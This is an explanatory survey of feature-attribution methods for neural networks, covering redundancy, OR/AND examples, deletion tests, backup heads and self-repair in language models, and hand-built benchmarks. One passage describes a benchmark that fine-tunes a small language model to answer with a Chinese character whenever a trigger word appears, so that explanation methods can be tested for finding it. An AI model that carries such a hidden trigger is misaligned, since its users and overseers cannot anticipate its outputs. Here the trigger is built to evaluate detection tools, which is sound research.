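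Neither set of scores fully describes the model. Shapley values are the same for OR, AND and the average, so a user can't tell from them whether one phrase would have been enough. Leave-one-out separates these three functions, but it gives OR the same scores as a model that ignores both phrases. With three active features, it also gives all zeros for both OR and a vote that needs any two of the three. Such ambiguities arise because a function of n on/off features has 2ⁿ outputs, while an attribution has only n numbers. With ten features, there are 1,024 outputs but only ten scores.

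Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in the table only because of the formulas chosen for OR and AND. The minimum of two inputs also behaves like AND when the inputs are on or off, but the two methods can disagree on it. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the path, while Shapley values give ½ to each input. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, notes that Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these answers subjective.

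Asking people doesn't settle the matter, because it shows only which answer they find plausible. Lundberg and Lee, who developed SHAP, asked participants to divide credit for the maximum of 5, 4 and 0, presented as a story about three people earning money. They answered 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. But Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, point out that Lundberg and Lee don't report how many people took part or what instructions they received.

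### Deletion tests under redundancy

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe a deletion test on an OR with two active inputs. Deleting the first feature doesn't change the output, so whichever feature is deleted first appears useless. In either order, the output goes 1, 1, 0, and the area under the curve is 1.5. For AND, the output goes 1, 0, 0, and the area is 0.5. This difference comes entirely from the model, even though a smaller area is supposed to indicate a more faithful ranking.

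Adding a weaker feature shows how redundancy affects the comparison between rankings. Let the output be OR(x₁, x₂) + 0.2x₃, with all three features active, so it starts at 1.2. Since x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable, there are three distinct rankings, with x₃ first, second or third.

| Order | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 2.0 | 2.6 |
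| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The order x₁, x₃, x₂ is the worst under deletion and the best under insertion. Deletion lowers the output quickly only if both substitutes, x₁ and x₂, are removed early, while insertion raises it quickly if one substitute is added and then x₃. A researcher who reported only one test could therefore conclude that this ranking is the best or the worst, depending on the test.

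Deletion can still expose some errors. Leave-one-out scores the three features 0, 0 and 0.2, so it ranks the weak feature first. It does worse on both tests than the Shapley order, x₁, x₂, x₃. *TempShap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in time-series forecasting models. When two features were highly correlated, leave-one-out credited the pair with about half of their joint value, because the remaining feature substituted for the removed one. Deleting inputs in successive batches then showed whether a ranking had left substitutes in place. Two methods based on Shapley values each beat another method, PAX-TS, in 24 of 27 runs. On a dataset with little redundancy, all the methods nearly tied.

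A deletion curve alone doesn't show whether redundancy shaped it. In *MCIR* (2026), the deletion curves for several methods converge as more features are removed. The remaining features may be compensating for deleted ones they correlate with, but the paper concedes that the curves can't identify the cause. Retraining the model after each deletion, as ROAR does, can also mislead when features are redundant. Zhou and colleagues explain that if a model uses only x₁ and a retrained model reaches the same accuracy with x₂, the test will wrongly reject x₁ as the correct attribution.

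### Sufficient sets and joint effects

One remedy is to report sets of features instead of individual scores. A set is sufficient if its features alone are enough to produce the output, and minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. OR has two minimal sufficient sets, {x₁} and {x₂}, while AND has one, {x₁, x₂}. The two-out-of-three vote has three, one for each pair. These lists are enough to distinguish all the cases that individual scores are not enough to distinguish.

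*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) pairs this idea with necessary sets, whose removal leaves the output uninformative. In OR, either feature alone is sufficient, but a necessary set must include both. In AND, either feature alone is necessary, but a sufficient set must include both. Sarpong and Commey describe two common measures for text models that test necessity and sufficiency separately. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features remain. A higher comprehensiveness value is meant to be better, as is a lower sufficiency value. If an explanation names just one feature, both drops are 0 for OR and 1 for AND, so the OR explanation passes only on sufficiency and the AND explanation only on comprehensiveness.

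Camburu and colleagues use a hand-written model that scores film reviews to show how sufficient sets and Shapley values can conflict. The model returns 0.9 if a review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7. The only minimal sufficient set is {"nice"}, but the Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", because the model would still have returned 0.6 for "good" if "nice" had been absent.

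Someone who wants to know which word produced this output will prefer the set, while someone who wants to know what the model responds to will prefer the Shapley values. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adopts the first standard and calls Shapley values misleading because they can rank features irrelevant to such sets above relevant ones. That conclusion depends on taking the sets as the ground truth, but Camburu and colleagues regard both answers as legitimate.

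Minimal sufficient sets can also omit features that the model used. In another of their examples, a beer review praises the appearance (+1) and the smell (+0.6) but criticises the taste (−0.6), and the model adds these scores to get 1. The words about appearance are enough to produce 1, so the minimal set omits the smell and the taste, although the model used both. Many methods also return only one set even when several exist.

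For some images, a real image classifier can rely on any of several groups of features. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and looked for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence when the rest were blurred or blacked out. For 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. The widest search found two groups with no patch in common for 15% of the images, but only one group for 79%. When groups could share a patch, 59% of the images still had only one. Most images therefore showed no redundancy between separate regions, although a heuristic search can miss groups.

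Redundancy varies by model. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, ran a similar search on 13 networks and 5,000 images. DeiT-S, an image transformer, averaged 9.0 minimal sets of 7.7 patches. A version trained to imitate a convolutional network, an older type of image model, averaged 10.2 sets of 5.8 patches.

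Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from these sets and counted the combinations that kept at least half of the original confidence. They found 2,408 per image for the ordinary version and 468 for the imitator. The ordinary version's confidence thus accumulated from many parts, while the imitator behaved more like an OR between small groups of patches. Comparing deletion scores across such models would mix differences in the explanations with differences in redundancy.

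Showing several sufficient sets may help users predict a model's behavior. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people predicted how a network would respond to partly covered images. They were right 57% of the time without an explanation and 86% of the time with a graph of several sufficient sets. Heatmaps, which show one score for each part of the image, made no significant difference. The study used images with multiple sufficient sets, the case where a single heatmap works worst.

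Another remedy is to report how features act together. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, measure how much a feature reduces the prediction error in every possible context, where a context is a set of other features that are present. They then split the result into three parts:

- **Unique:** the smallest gain in any context.
- **Redundant:** the gain when the feature is alone, minus the smallest gain.
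- **Synergistic:** the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when the feature is alone.

When the correct answer is 1 and absent features are set to zero, each input of OR scores 0 for unique, 1 for redundant and 0 for synergistic, while each input of AND scores 0, 0 and 1. The profile therefore distinguishes OR from AND, which Shapley values do not. But it still reduces 2ⁿ outputs to three numbers per feature. Each feature in a two-out-of-three vote scores 0, 0 and 1, the same as in an AND of three features, even though the vote still outputs 1 when one feature is absent.

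The computation these remedies require grows quickly with the number of features. An image of 49 patches has about 560 trillion subsets, so Shitole and colleagues used a heuristic search. Aghilar and colleagues tried every combination of ten model components but had to sample when they divided X-ray images into 196 patches. Sampling may miss the context in which a feature adds least, so it tends to overstate how unique the feature is and understate its redundancy.

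Scoring only pairs of features takes less computation, but it isn't always enough. For a function that is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, Aghilar and colleagues prove that some pairwise scoring methods give every pair a score of zero, while others misleadingly spread the three-way effect across the pairs.

### Redundancy in the data and in the function

Redundancy can be in the data, the function or the model's internal components, and one kind doesn't imply another. Data is redundant when several features carry the same information about the target. A model trained on redundant data may still use only one of those features, and may even fail to use a signal that the designers planted. For example, the model f = x₁ in the previous section doesn't use the copied feature x₂, so deleting x₁ changes the output.

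In the spam filter, by contrast, the redundancy is in the function. Even if the two phrases occur independently in ordinary email, either is enough to block a message. Measures from information theory can miss this. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) proves that, for two inputs and any target, a standard measure of redundant information is zero once an intervention makes the inputs independent. An OR of two independent inputs therefore has no redundancy by this measure, although either input being 1 is enough to make the output 1.

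Confusing the two kinds of redundancy can distort a benchmark. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability score that is highest when merging redundant features leaves the explanation unchanged, because a reliable method shouldn't arbitrarily favour one copy over another. This is reasonable for OR, which treats its inputs alike. But f = x₁ uses only x₁, so a method that correctly favoured x₁ over its copy would lose points.

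### Redundancy among internal components

Researchers also attribute outputs to the parts of a model. In a transformer language model, these parts include attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons. Researchers usually measure a part's importance by ablation, which means replacing its output with zero, an average value or its output on another text. Ablating one part at a time is leave-one-out applied to parts of the model, so it should miss an OR in the same way.

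In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this argument for circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out a task. They compare two interventions. The first runs the model on a normal text and replaces one connection's signal with its value from an altered text. This detects every input to an AND, because losing any one breaks it, but not every input to an OR. The second runs the model on the altered text and restores one connection's normal signal. This detects every input to an OR, because any one is enough, but not every input to an AND. Both interventions detect connections whose effects add independently, so using the two together separates the three types.

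Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. The inputs to an OR nearly always came from components with the same function, as expected of backups. Combining the interventions avoids an intractable search through all combinations, but it assumes that the connections fall into these three types. A two-out-of-three vote fits none of them, because neither removing nor restoring one input changes the output. The sorting also mislabels some connections unless both interventions select a similar number.

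Several experiments from 2026 measure how much single ablations can miss. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers (four layers of four heads, width 128) to sort lists of numbers. In each of ten training runs, Ye looked for components that had large gradients but did little harm when removed individually. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one run, removing single components slightly improved accuracy on average, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

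Ye reports that removing the heads together does 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint loss by the average loss from removing a single head, instead of by the sum of those losses. Ye counts 35 such heads across the ten runs, an average of 3.5 per run. If the joint removals covered all of them, the single losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss would be about four times that sum.

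An OR would produce this excess, but small, independent losses could also add up until whole lists fail, because a list counts as correct only if every number is in the right place. The pattern also varied between runs. In one, the average single loss was 9 points and the joint loss only 14. The models were tiny, and Ye leaves open whether the result holds for pretrained language models.

### Self-repair

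Larger models can also seem to compensate for the loss of a component, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by taking the component's direct effect and subtracting how far the correct next word's score falls after ablation. The direct effect is the amount the component adds to that score without passing through later components. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair.

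Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several families of models, including Pythia-1B. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between words. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of it came from normalization, which divides the model's running total by its overall size, rather than from a backup component. Ablating a head often shrinks the total, so the division leaves everything else larger.

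The best-known backup heads are in GPT-2 small. In the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". Three of the model's 144 attention heads do much of the name copying. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68.

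To find such backups, Gong and colleagues compare each head's effect in two states:

1. Ablate the head in the intact model and measure the size of the change in the output.
2. Ablate the three primary heads, then ablate the same head as well and measure the further change.
3. Subtract the first size from the second, and rank the heads by the difference.

For OR, ablating x₂ changes nothing while x₁ is present but changes the output by 1 once x₁ is removed, so the difference is 1. For AND, the difference is −1, because ablating x₂ changes the output only while x₁ is present. The method needs two runs per candidate, plus two shared runs, instead of a run for every combination of heads.

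The ranking recovered the eight backups among 141 candidates with a ROC-AUC of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Average precision, which is stricter about the top of the ranking, was 0.557 against 0.098, so the list still contained false positives. When Gong and colleagues ablated other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40. This is good evidence that the method detects backups for these particular heads rather than a general response to damage.

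The comparison with intact-model methods is uneven, however, because the analyst must tell the new method which primary heads to remove. A gradient method given the same before-and-after comparison reached 0.938. A task-specific measure scored 0.971, but a high score is expected because it is close to the measure researchers originally used to identify the backups. Beyond these eight heads, Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a separate measure of repair across four mechanisms. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123.

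Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backup components were already responding to the ablated component, rather than switching on after the damage, and that the apparent repair depends on how strongly the ablation changes that component's signal. They measure this strength on a scale where +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching text with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. Setting the neuron to zero puts the true statement at −2, well past the opposite answer, but puts the false statement at +2, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. Such differences could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed.

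Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. They changed the signal of one or two key neurons in steps and measured the contributions of later parts of the model. Of the 81 parts that the signal could reach, 68 reliably changed their contributions linearly with the signal, 52 of them in the opposite direction. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at other strengths, explaining 65 to 91% of the variation. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also changed linearly, all in the opposite direction to the signal.

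A component that always counteracts another can appear to repair its loss without being a backup. Suppose one component adds 1 to the output and a later one always subtracts 60% of whatever the first adds. Ablating the first lowers the output by only 0.4, so the formula of Rushing and Nanda gives 0.6 of self-repair, although no component has taken over the first one's role. But a real backup can also respond linearly. In the smooth version of OR, the contribution of x₂ is 1 − x₁, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x₁ disappears. Once the first signal is gone, x₂ supplies the whole output, whereas the subtracting component contributes nothing.

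The evidence against a sudden switch is strongest for the task that Ahmad and colleagues studied, which had one type of question and one answer position. They selected parts of the models whose outputs had a readable connection to truth or falsity. The straight line holds only for signals between the normal value and its opposite. Whether or not the switch is sudden, the effect of a single ablation is a poor ground truth for a component's importance, because it also depends on how the rest of the model responds.

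## Tests of one property: hand-built models and randomised weights

A network can classify its training data perfectly and still ignore features that the designers of the data meant it to use. Zhang and colleagues show this with a training set of two images. One has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other has a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The trained network classified both images correctly, and still did so when only the edge shapes remained. With only the central shapes, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. A benchmark that required explanations to credit the central shapes would have the blame problem.

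Designers can avoid this problem by setting the network's weights by hand. The network then computes exactly the rule that generated the labels, so a wrong attribution can't be due to the model having learned a different rule. The drawback is that a hand-built network may work quite differently from one trained on the same task.

### The behaviours in XAI-Units

Lee and colleagues modelled XAI-Units on unit tests in software, which check one small part of a program in isolation. They pair each of seven generators of tabular data with a hand-built network:

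- **Weighted sum:** each feature adds its value times a fixed weight.
- **Conflict:** an on/off feature cancels the effect of another feature.
- **Interaction:** an on/off feature changes the weight of another feature. For example, salary may count for more in one age group than in another.
- **Pertinent negative:** a value of zero is informative, as a heart rate of zero would be.
- **Uncertainty:** some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they don't affect the prediction.
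- **Shattered gradient:** the slope changes abruptly at a point where the output barely changes.
- **Logic:** the output is a formula such as AND or OR.

For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on the same data. They ran each test five times with different random starting weights.

The correct scores usually come from the leave-one-out formula with a baseline of zero. For a weighted sum, this gives each feature's weight times its value. All the methods had zero or near-zero error on this test.

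Conflicts need a different procedure. In the earlier example of a normal temperature (x = 1) and a fever-reducing drug (c = 1), leave-one-out gives the temperature a score of 0. The benchmark instead removes the drug first, which raises the output from 0 to 1, and then the temperature, which lowers it back to 0. The correct scores are therefore 1 for the temperature and −1 for the drug.

The table gives the mean squared error on three of the tests, for the hand-built network and then for the trained one. It includes three methods not defined earlier. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the baseline input and passes the differences back through the network. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders, while KernelSHAP estimates them by fitting a weighted linear model.

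| Method | Conflict | Interaction | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.175 / 0.108 | 0.000 / 0.124 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.034 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 / 0.061 | 0.000 / 0.089 | 0.000 / 0.033 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.010 / 0.034 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.352 / 0.180 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.064 / 0.063 |

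### Conflicts and zero gradients

Integrated gradients had about three times the error of Shapley sampling on the hand-built conflict network, but nearly the same error on the trained network. Lee and colleagues say the difference comes from how the hand-built network cancels a feature.

The network consists of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A simple version of the cancellation is f = ReLU(x − 10c). With both features at 1, the unit receives −9, so its output and slope are both zero. The unit also receives a negative number at every point on the straight line between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), so the slope is zero there too. Integrated gradients therefore gives both features zero and does not show that c cancels x.

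The function x(1 − c) gives the same outputs as this ReLU for x between 0 and 10 and c equal to 0 or 1. But for x(1 − c), integrated gradients gives ½ and −½, as the first section showed. The method's result therefore depends on how the network computes the cancellation, even when the outputs on all real inputs are the same. Lee and colleagues suspect, but didn't directly test, that the trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so that fewer signals disappear.

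Shapley values depend only on the outputs for different combinations of features, so they are ½ and −½ for both versions. Their mean squared error against the benchmark's answer of 1 and −1 is ¼, while two zeros have an error of 1. In the benchmark itself, Shapley sampling had about a third of the error of integrated gradients. Much of the remaining error may therefore come from the benchmark's definition of the correct answer.

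The interaction test shows how much that definition matters. Suppose a salary of x = 1 has a weight of 2 for younger clients (c = 0) and 5 for older ones (c = 1), and the client is older. The benchmark removes the salary first, which lowers the output from 5 to 0, and then the age, which changes nothing, so the correct scores are 5 for the salary and 0 for the age. If it had removed the age first, as it removes the drug first in the conflict test, the correct scores would have been 2 and 3. Shapley values average the two orders and give 3.5 and 1.5, so even exact Shapley values can't get a perfect result on this test.

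A conflict is also a special case of an interaction, in which the weight is 1 without the drug and 0 with it. Under the interaction test's rule, the correct scores for the temperature and the drug would both be zero, and integrated gradients would be perfect. The conflict rule is better for users who want to see that two features opposed each other, but neither rule follows from the network's function alone.

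KernelSHAP's error of 0.470, against 0.055 for Shapley sampling, suggests that it used too few combinations of features. KernelSHAP chooses its weights so that, if it includes every combination, the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values, however nonlinear the network is. With the same baseline, it should then match Shapley sampling. The error therefore doesn't arise, as Lee and colleagues suggest, because methods based on linear models struggle with nonlinear networks. The result is a useful warning about the software's settings, but it doesn't count against Shapley values.

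The pertinent-negative test is also flawed. Lee and colleagues say that a heart rate of zero should ideally get a nonzero score, but the formula in their appendix replaces the feature with zero. That changes nothing when the feature is already zero, so the correct score under this formula is zero. The perfect scores of integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley sampling on the hand-built network therefore don't show that these methods handle meaningful zeros. The test did expose a problem with gradient times input, which had an error of 11.9 on the same network.

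For shattered gradients, the benchmark has no correct scores and measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Shapley sampling was the most stable method, at 0.825 on the hand-built network and 0.999 on the trained one. Results on the hand-built network understated the problem for integrated gradients, which rose from 1.9 there to 17.9 on the trained network, and for gradient times input, which rose from 1.9 to 96.6.

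### The definition behind the OR test

In the logic tests, each of ten features is either true (+1) or false (−1). When an OR outputs true, the benchmark compares the input with one in which every feature is false. It splits the difference in output, which is 2, equally among the true features, so if two are true, each gets 1.

This definition favours methods that divide credit. With the all-false input as the baseline, Shapley values give the same answer, while leave-one-out gives both features zero. The benchmark also splits the credit equally for an AND whose features are all true, so a method can get a perfect score on both tests without showing whether one feature would have been enough.

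The errors are easier to judge against an explanation that gives every feature zero. If all 1,024 combinations of true and false are equally common, that explanation has an error of about 0.09 on the OR test. LIME's error of 0.064 is only modestly lower, and KernelSHAP's 0.352 is nearly four times as high.

### A software error in DeepLIFT

The uncertainty test revealed a discrepancy in Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods. The network in this test scores each class, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so a feature that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities and should get an attribution of zero. On the hand-built network, every method gave this result except DeepLIFT, which had an error of 62.9.

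DeepLIFT's designers recommend explaining the raw scores and then normalising the attributions by subtracting each feature's average contribution across the classes. A feature that adds 2 to each of three scores, for example, has an average contribution of 2, so its normalised attributions are zero. Captum applied the normalisation when users explained the probabilities, but not when they explained the raw scores. Switching to the raw scores reduced the error to 0.991, and adding the normalisation reduced it to zero.

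On the trained network, the default version of DeepLIFT had an error of 0.002, lower than integrated gradients' 0.006. A benchmark that used only trained networks would have given no reason to look for a fault. On the hand-built network, the error was large and had few possible causes.

### Images and a trigger word

XAI-Units also includes image and text tests, but these use trained models, so the correct attribution is less certain. The images show shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds, and the score is the share of attribution that falls on the foreground object.

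When every object appeared equally often on every background, the three methods tested scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on a convolutional network. When certain objects appeared more often with certain backgrounds, the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.53. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's use of the background. If they are right, the explanations were still faithful, and the scores fell because the model was different.

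For the text test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the rare word "bumfuzzle" appeared in the prompt. They trained one version mildly and another more aggressively. The score compares the attribution on the trigger word with the positive attribution across the prompt, and a score of 1 means all the positive attribution falls on the trigger.

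| Method | Mild version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Feature ablation is leave-one-out applied to tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. It failed almost completely on one version of the model and scored perfectly on the other, although both versions responded to the trigger every time. The aggressive version had lost much of its general ability. It solved 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50% for the original model and the mild version.

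Training a model to respond to a word does not determine how it produces that response. The mild version may still recognise the trigger when one of its tokens is missing (redundancy), or other parts of the prompt may affect how strongly it responds. Either would make a low score partly correct, so the blame problem returns even though the designers chose the behaviour.

The five methods ranked in the same order on both versions, which is some evidence that the order isn't an accident of one fine-tune. But the test suits feature ablation unusually well because a single word is decisive. With two trigger words in the prompt, feature ablation could fail as it does on OR. Integrated gradients has a different problem with text, because it evaluates the model at points between two tokens that don't correspond to any real input.

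### AttributionLab and the effect of unfamiliar inputs

Zhang and colleagues built larger networks by hand for AttributionLab. Their main one looks at coloured patches on a dark background and decides which colour covers the most pixels. To detect a colour, it must first recognise particular whole numbers, which it does with ReLU units:

g_i(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1) )

For whole numbers, g_i(x) is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The difference g₄(x) − g₅(x) is therefore 1 only when x is exactly 5. The network then works as follows:

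1. For each pixel, check whether the red, green and blue values match those of a target colour.
2. Add the three results, subtract 2 and apply ReLU, which gives 1 only if all three match.
3. Count the matching pixels for each target colour.
4. Apply softmax to the counts.

Every pixel of the winning colour supports the output equally, every pixel of a competing colour opposes it equally, and the background has no effect, so the correct scores are 1, −1 and 0 respectively. Zhang and colleagues measured how well each method's map matched these scores with F1, which is high only when the map covers the correct pixels and leaves out the others. A method needed an F1 of at least 0.5 to pass.

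Integrated gradients failed with the usual black baseline but passed with the true background, a grey so dark that people can barely tell it from black. Occlusion was similarly sensitive to the baseline. LIME's result depended on the software that divided the image into regions. DeepSHAP, a relative of DeepLIFT, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

Black caused trouble because Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the hand-built network extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and feed into the counts through random connections. These channels imitate the odd behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar inputs. The designers can switch this effect on or off without changing the rest of the network, which nobody can do with an ordinary trained network.

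They used this switch to examine the deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-N tests. Sensitivity-N removes random groups of pixels and compares the change in output with each group's total attribution. They compared each test's ranking of the attribution methods with the ranking based on the known correct scores. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Test | Unfamiliar inputs cause odd outputs | Effect switched off |
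|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

All three tests became less accurate when altered images could confuse the network, which supports the objection that Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017. The exact figures are doubtful, though, because the rankings of eight methods in the paper's appendix give correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the first column, not the values reported. The recalculated figures make the tests look worse, so the conclusion about altered images still holds.

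Slightly adapted versions of the three tests did much better in another AttributionLab network, which counts white pixels on a black background and returns the remainder after dividing the count by 30. Replacing a pixel with black produces an image this network can handle, and the tests had correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 with the correct ranking. Perturbation can therefore work well when the replacement value represents absence for the network, but no one knows which value does so for a trained photo classifier.

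### How far hand-built results carry over

Hand-built networks are most useful for finding the cause of a failure. In the conflict test, a blank explanation came from a zero slope, and in the uncertainty test, a large error came from one misplaced step in a library. AttributionLab traced a failure of integrated gradients to a slightly wrong shade of grey. In each case, the designers could change one thing and see the result, or follow the calculation by hand.

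If a method's developers claim that it is faithful for every network of a certain kind, a single failure on a hand-built network of that kind is also enough to refute them. Passing shows much less, and Zhang and colleagues present their test only as a way to find unfaithful methods.

The main objection to hand-built networks is that training doesn't produce networks like them. A trained network usually spreads a computation over many neurons, while a hand-built one may do it all in a single unit. AttributionLab's colour detectors are an extreme case. On the straight path from the grey background to one orange target colour, the detector's output stays at zero until the last 0.3% of the path. A method that misses such a narrow step may do better on a network that responds gradually.

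XAI-Units gives some evidence for this objection. Shapley sampling clearly beat integrated gradients on the hand-built conflict network, but on the trained one the scores were 0.068 and 0.060, a difference well within the variation between runs. Someone choosing a method for a trained network from the hand-built result alone would have wrongly expected Shapley sampling to do much better.

The trained result isn't a clean comparison either. The trained conflict network had a mean squared prediction error of 0.160, so it hadn't fully learned the rule that defines the correct scores, and a wrong score could again be due to the network rather than the explanation method. Designers could reduce this problem by applying the same removal procedure to the trained network's own outputs, which would test each method against what that network does.

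Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in VGG16, an ordinary photo classifier, where changing the baseline changed which objects integrated gradients highlighted. This suggests that sensitivity to baselines isn't limited to hand-built networks. But the correct attributions for the photographs aren't known, so the experiment can't show which baseline was right.

### Randomising the weights of a trained network

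A test on an ordinary trained network has to ask for something that doesn't require a known answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed such a test. A saliency map is an attribution shown as an image, and their requirement is that it should change when the network's learned weights do. The check works as follows:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
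2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue down the network, one layer or block at a time, until all the weights are random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also compared the network with one trained on shuffled labels. They ran the tests on Inception v3, a photo classifier, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing.

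The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. GradCAM uses activations and gradients in a late layer to produce a coarse map. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even after all the weights were randomised. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which makes the maps look sharp and convincing. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a classifier.

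For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on how similarity was measured. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised, and the maps stayed similar if the comparison ignored signs. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is. The digit therefore stays visible even when the signs of the scores inside it are random.

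Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report that Sundararajan and Taly made this point in defence of integrated gradients, which passes if the test keeps the signs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero once the last layer of an Inception model was random. A negative score means that a pixel counts against the output, so ignoring signs discards part of the explanation.

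Passing the check shows only that the map depends on the weights. For the model f = 3x₁ + x₂, a faulty method might report the weights in the wrong order, as 1 and 3. Its scores change whenever the weights do, so it passes, even though it gives the higher score to the wrong feature. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests as a way to rule methods out, but others have drawn stronger conclusions from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the weights of a new image model, found that the maps changed, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions were what the model sees, which the check can't establish.

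### Criticism and revised versions

A failure can also be misleading, because the check assumes that the correct explanation changes when the weights are randomised. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture of a digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. If a random network and a trained one both respond to the digit, their correct maps may look alike.

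They therefore designed tasks in which the maps for the trained and random networks should differ, and guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. In one, each image combined a photo from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with a photo from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first photo determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photos for the random one.

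The evidence is mainly example maps, and it doesn't overturn the original finding that the weights had almost no effect on the method's maps for ordinary photographs. But it shows that the choice of task can determine the result. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both methods they tested passed once the task was suitable.

Binder and colleagues object to using the similarity scores to rank methods. They prove that a standard measure of image similarity is very low for maps of independent random noise, because it depends on how the two maps vary together. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would therefore score very well. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, which may partly explain why they score well.

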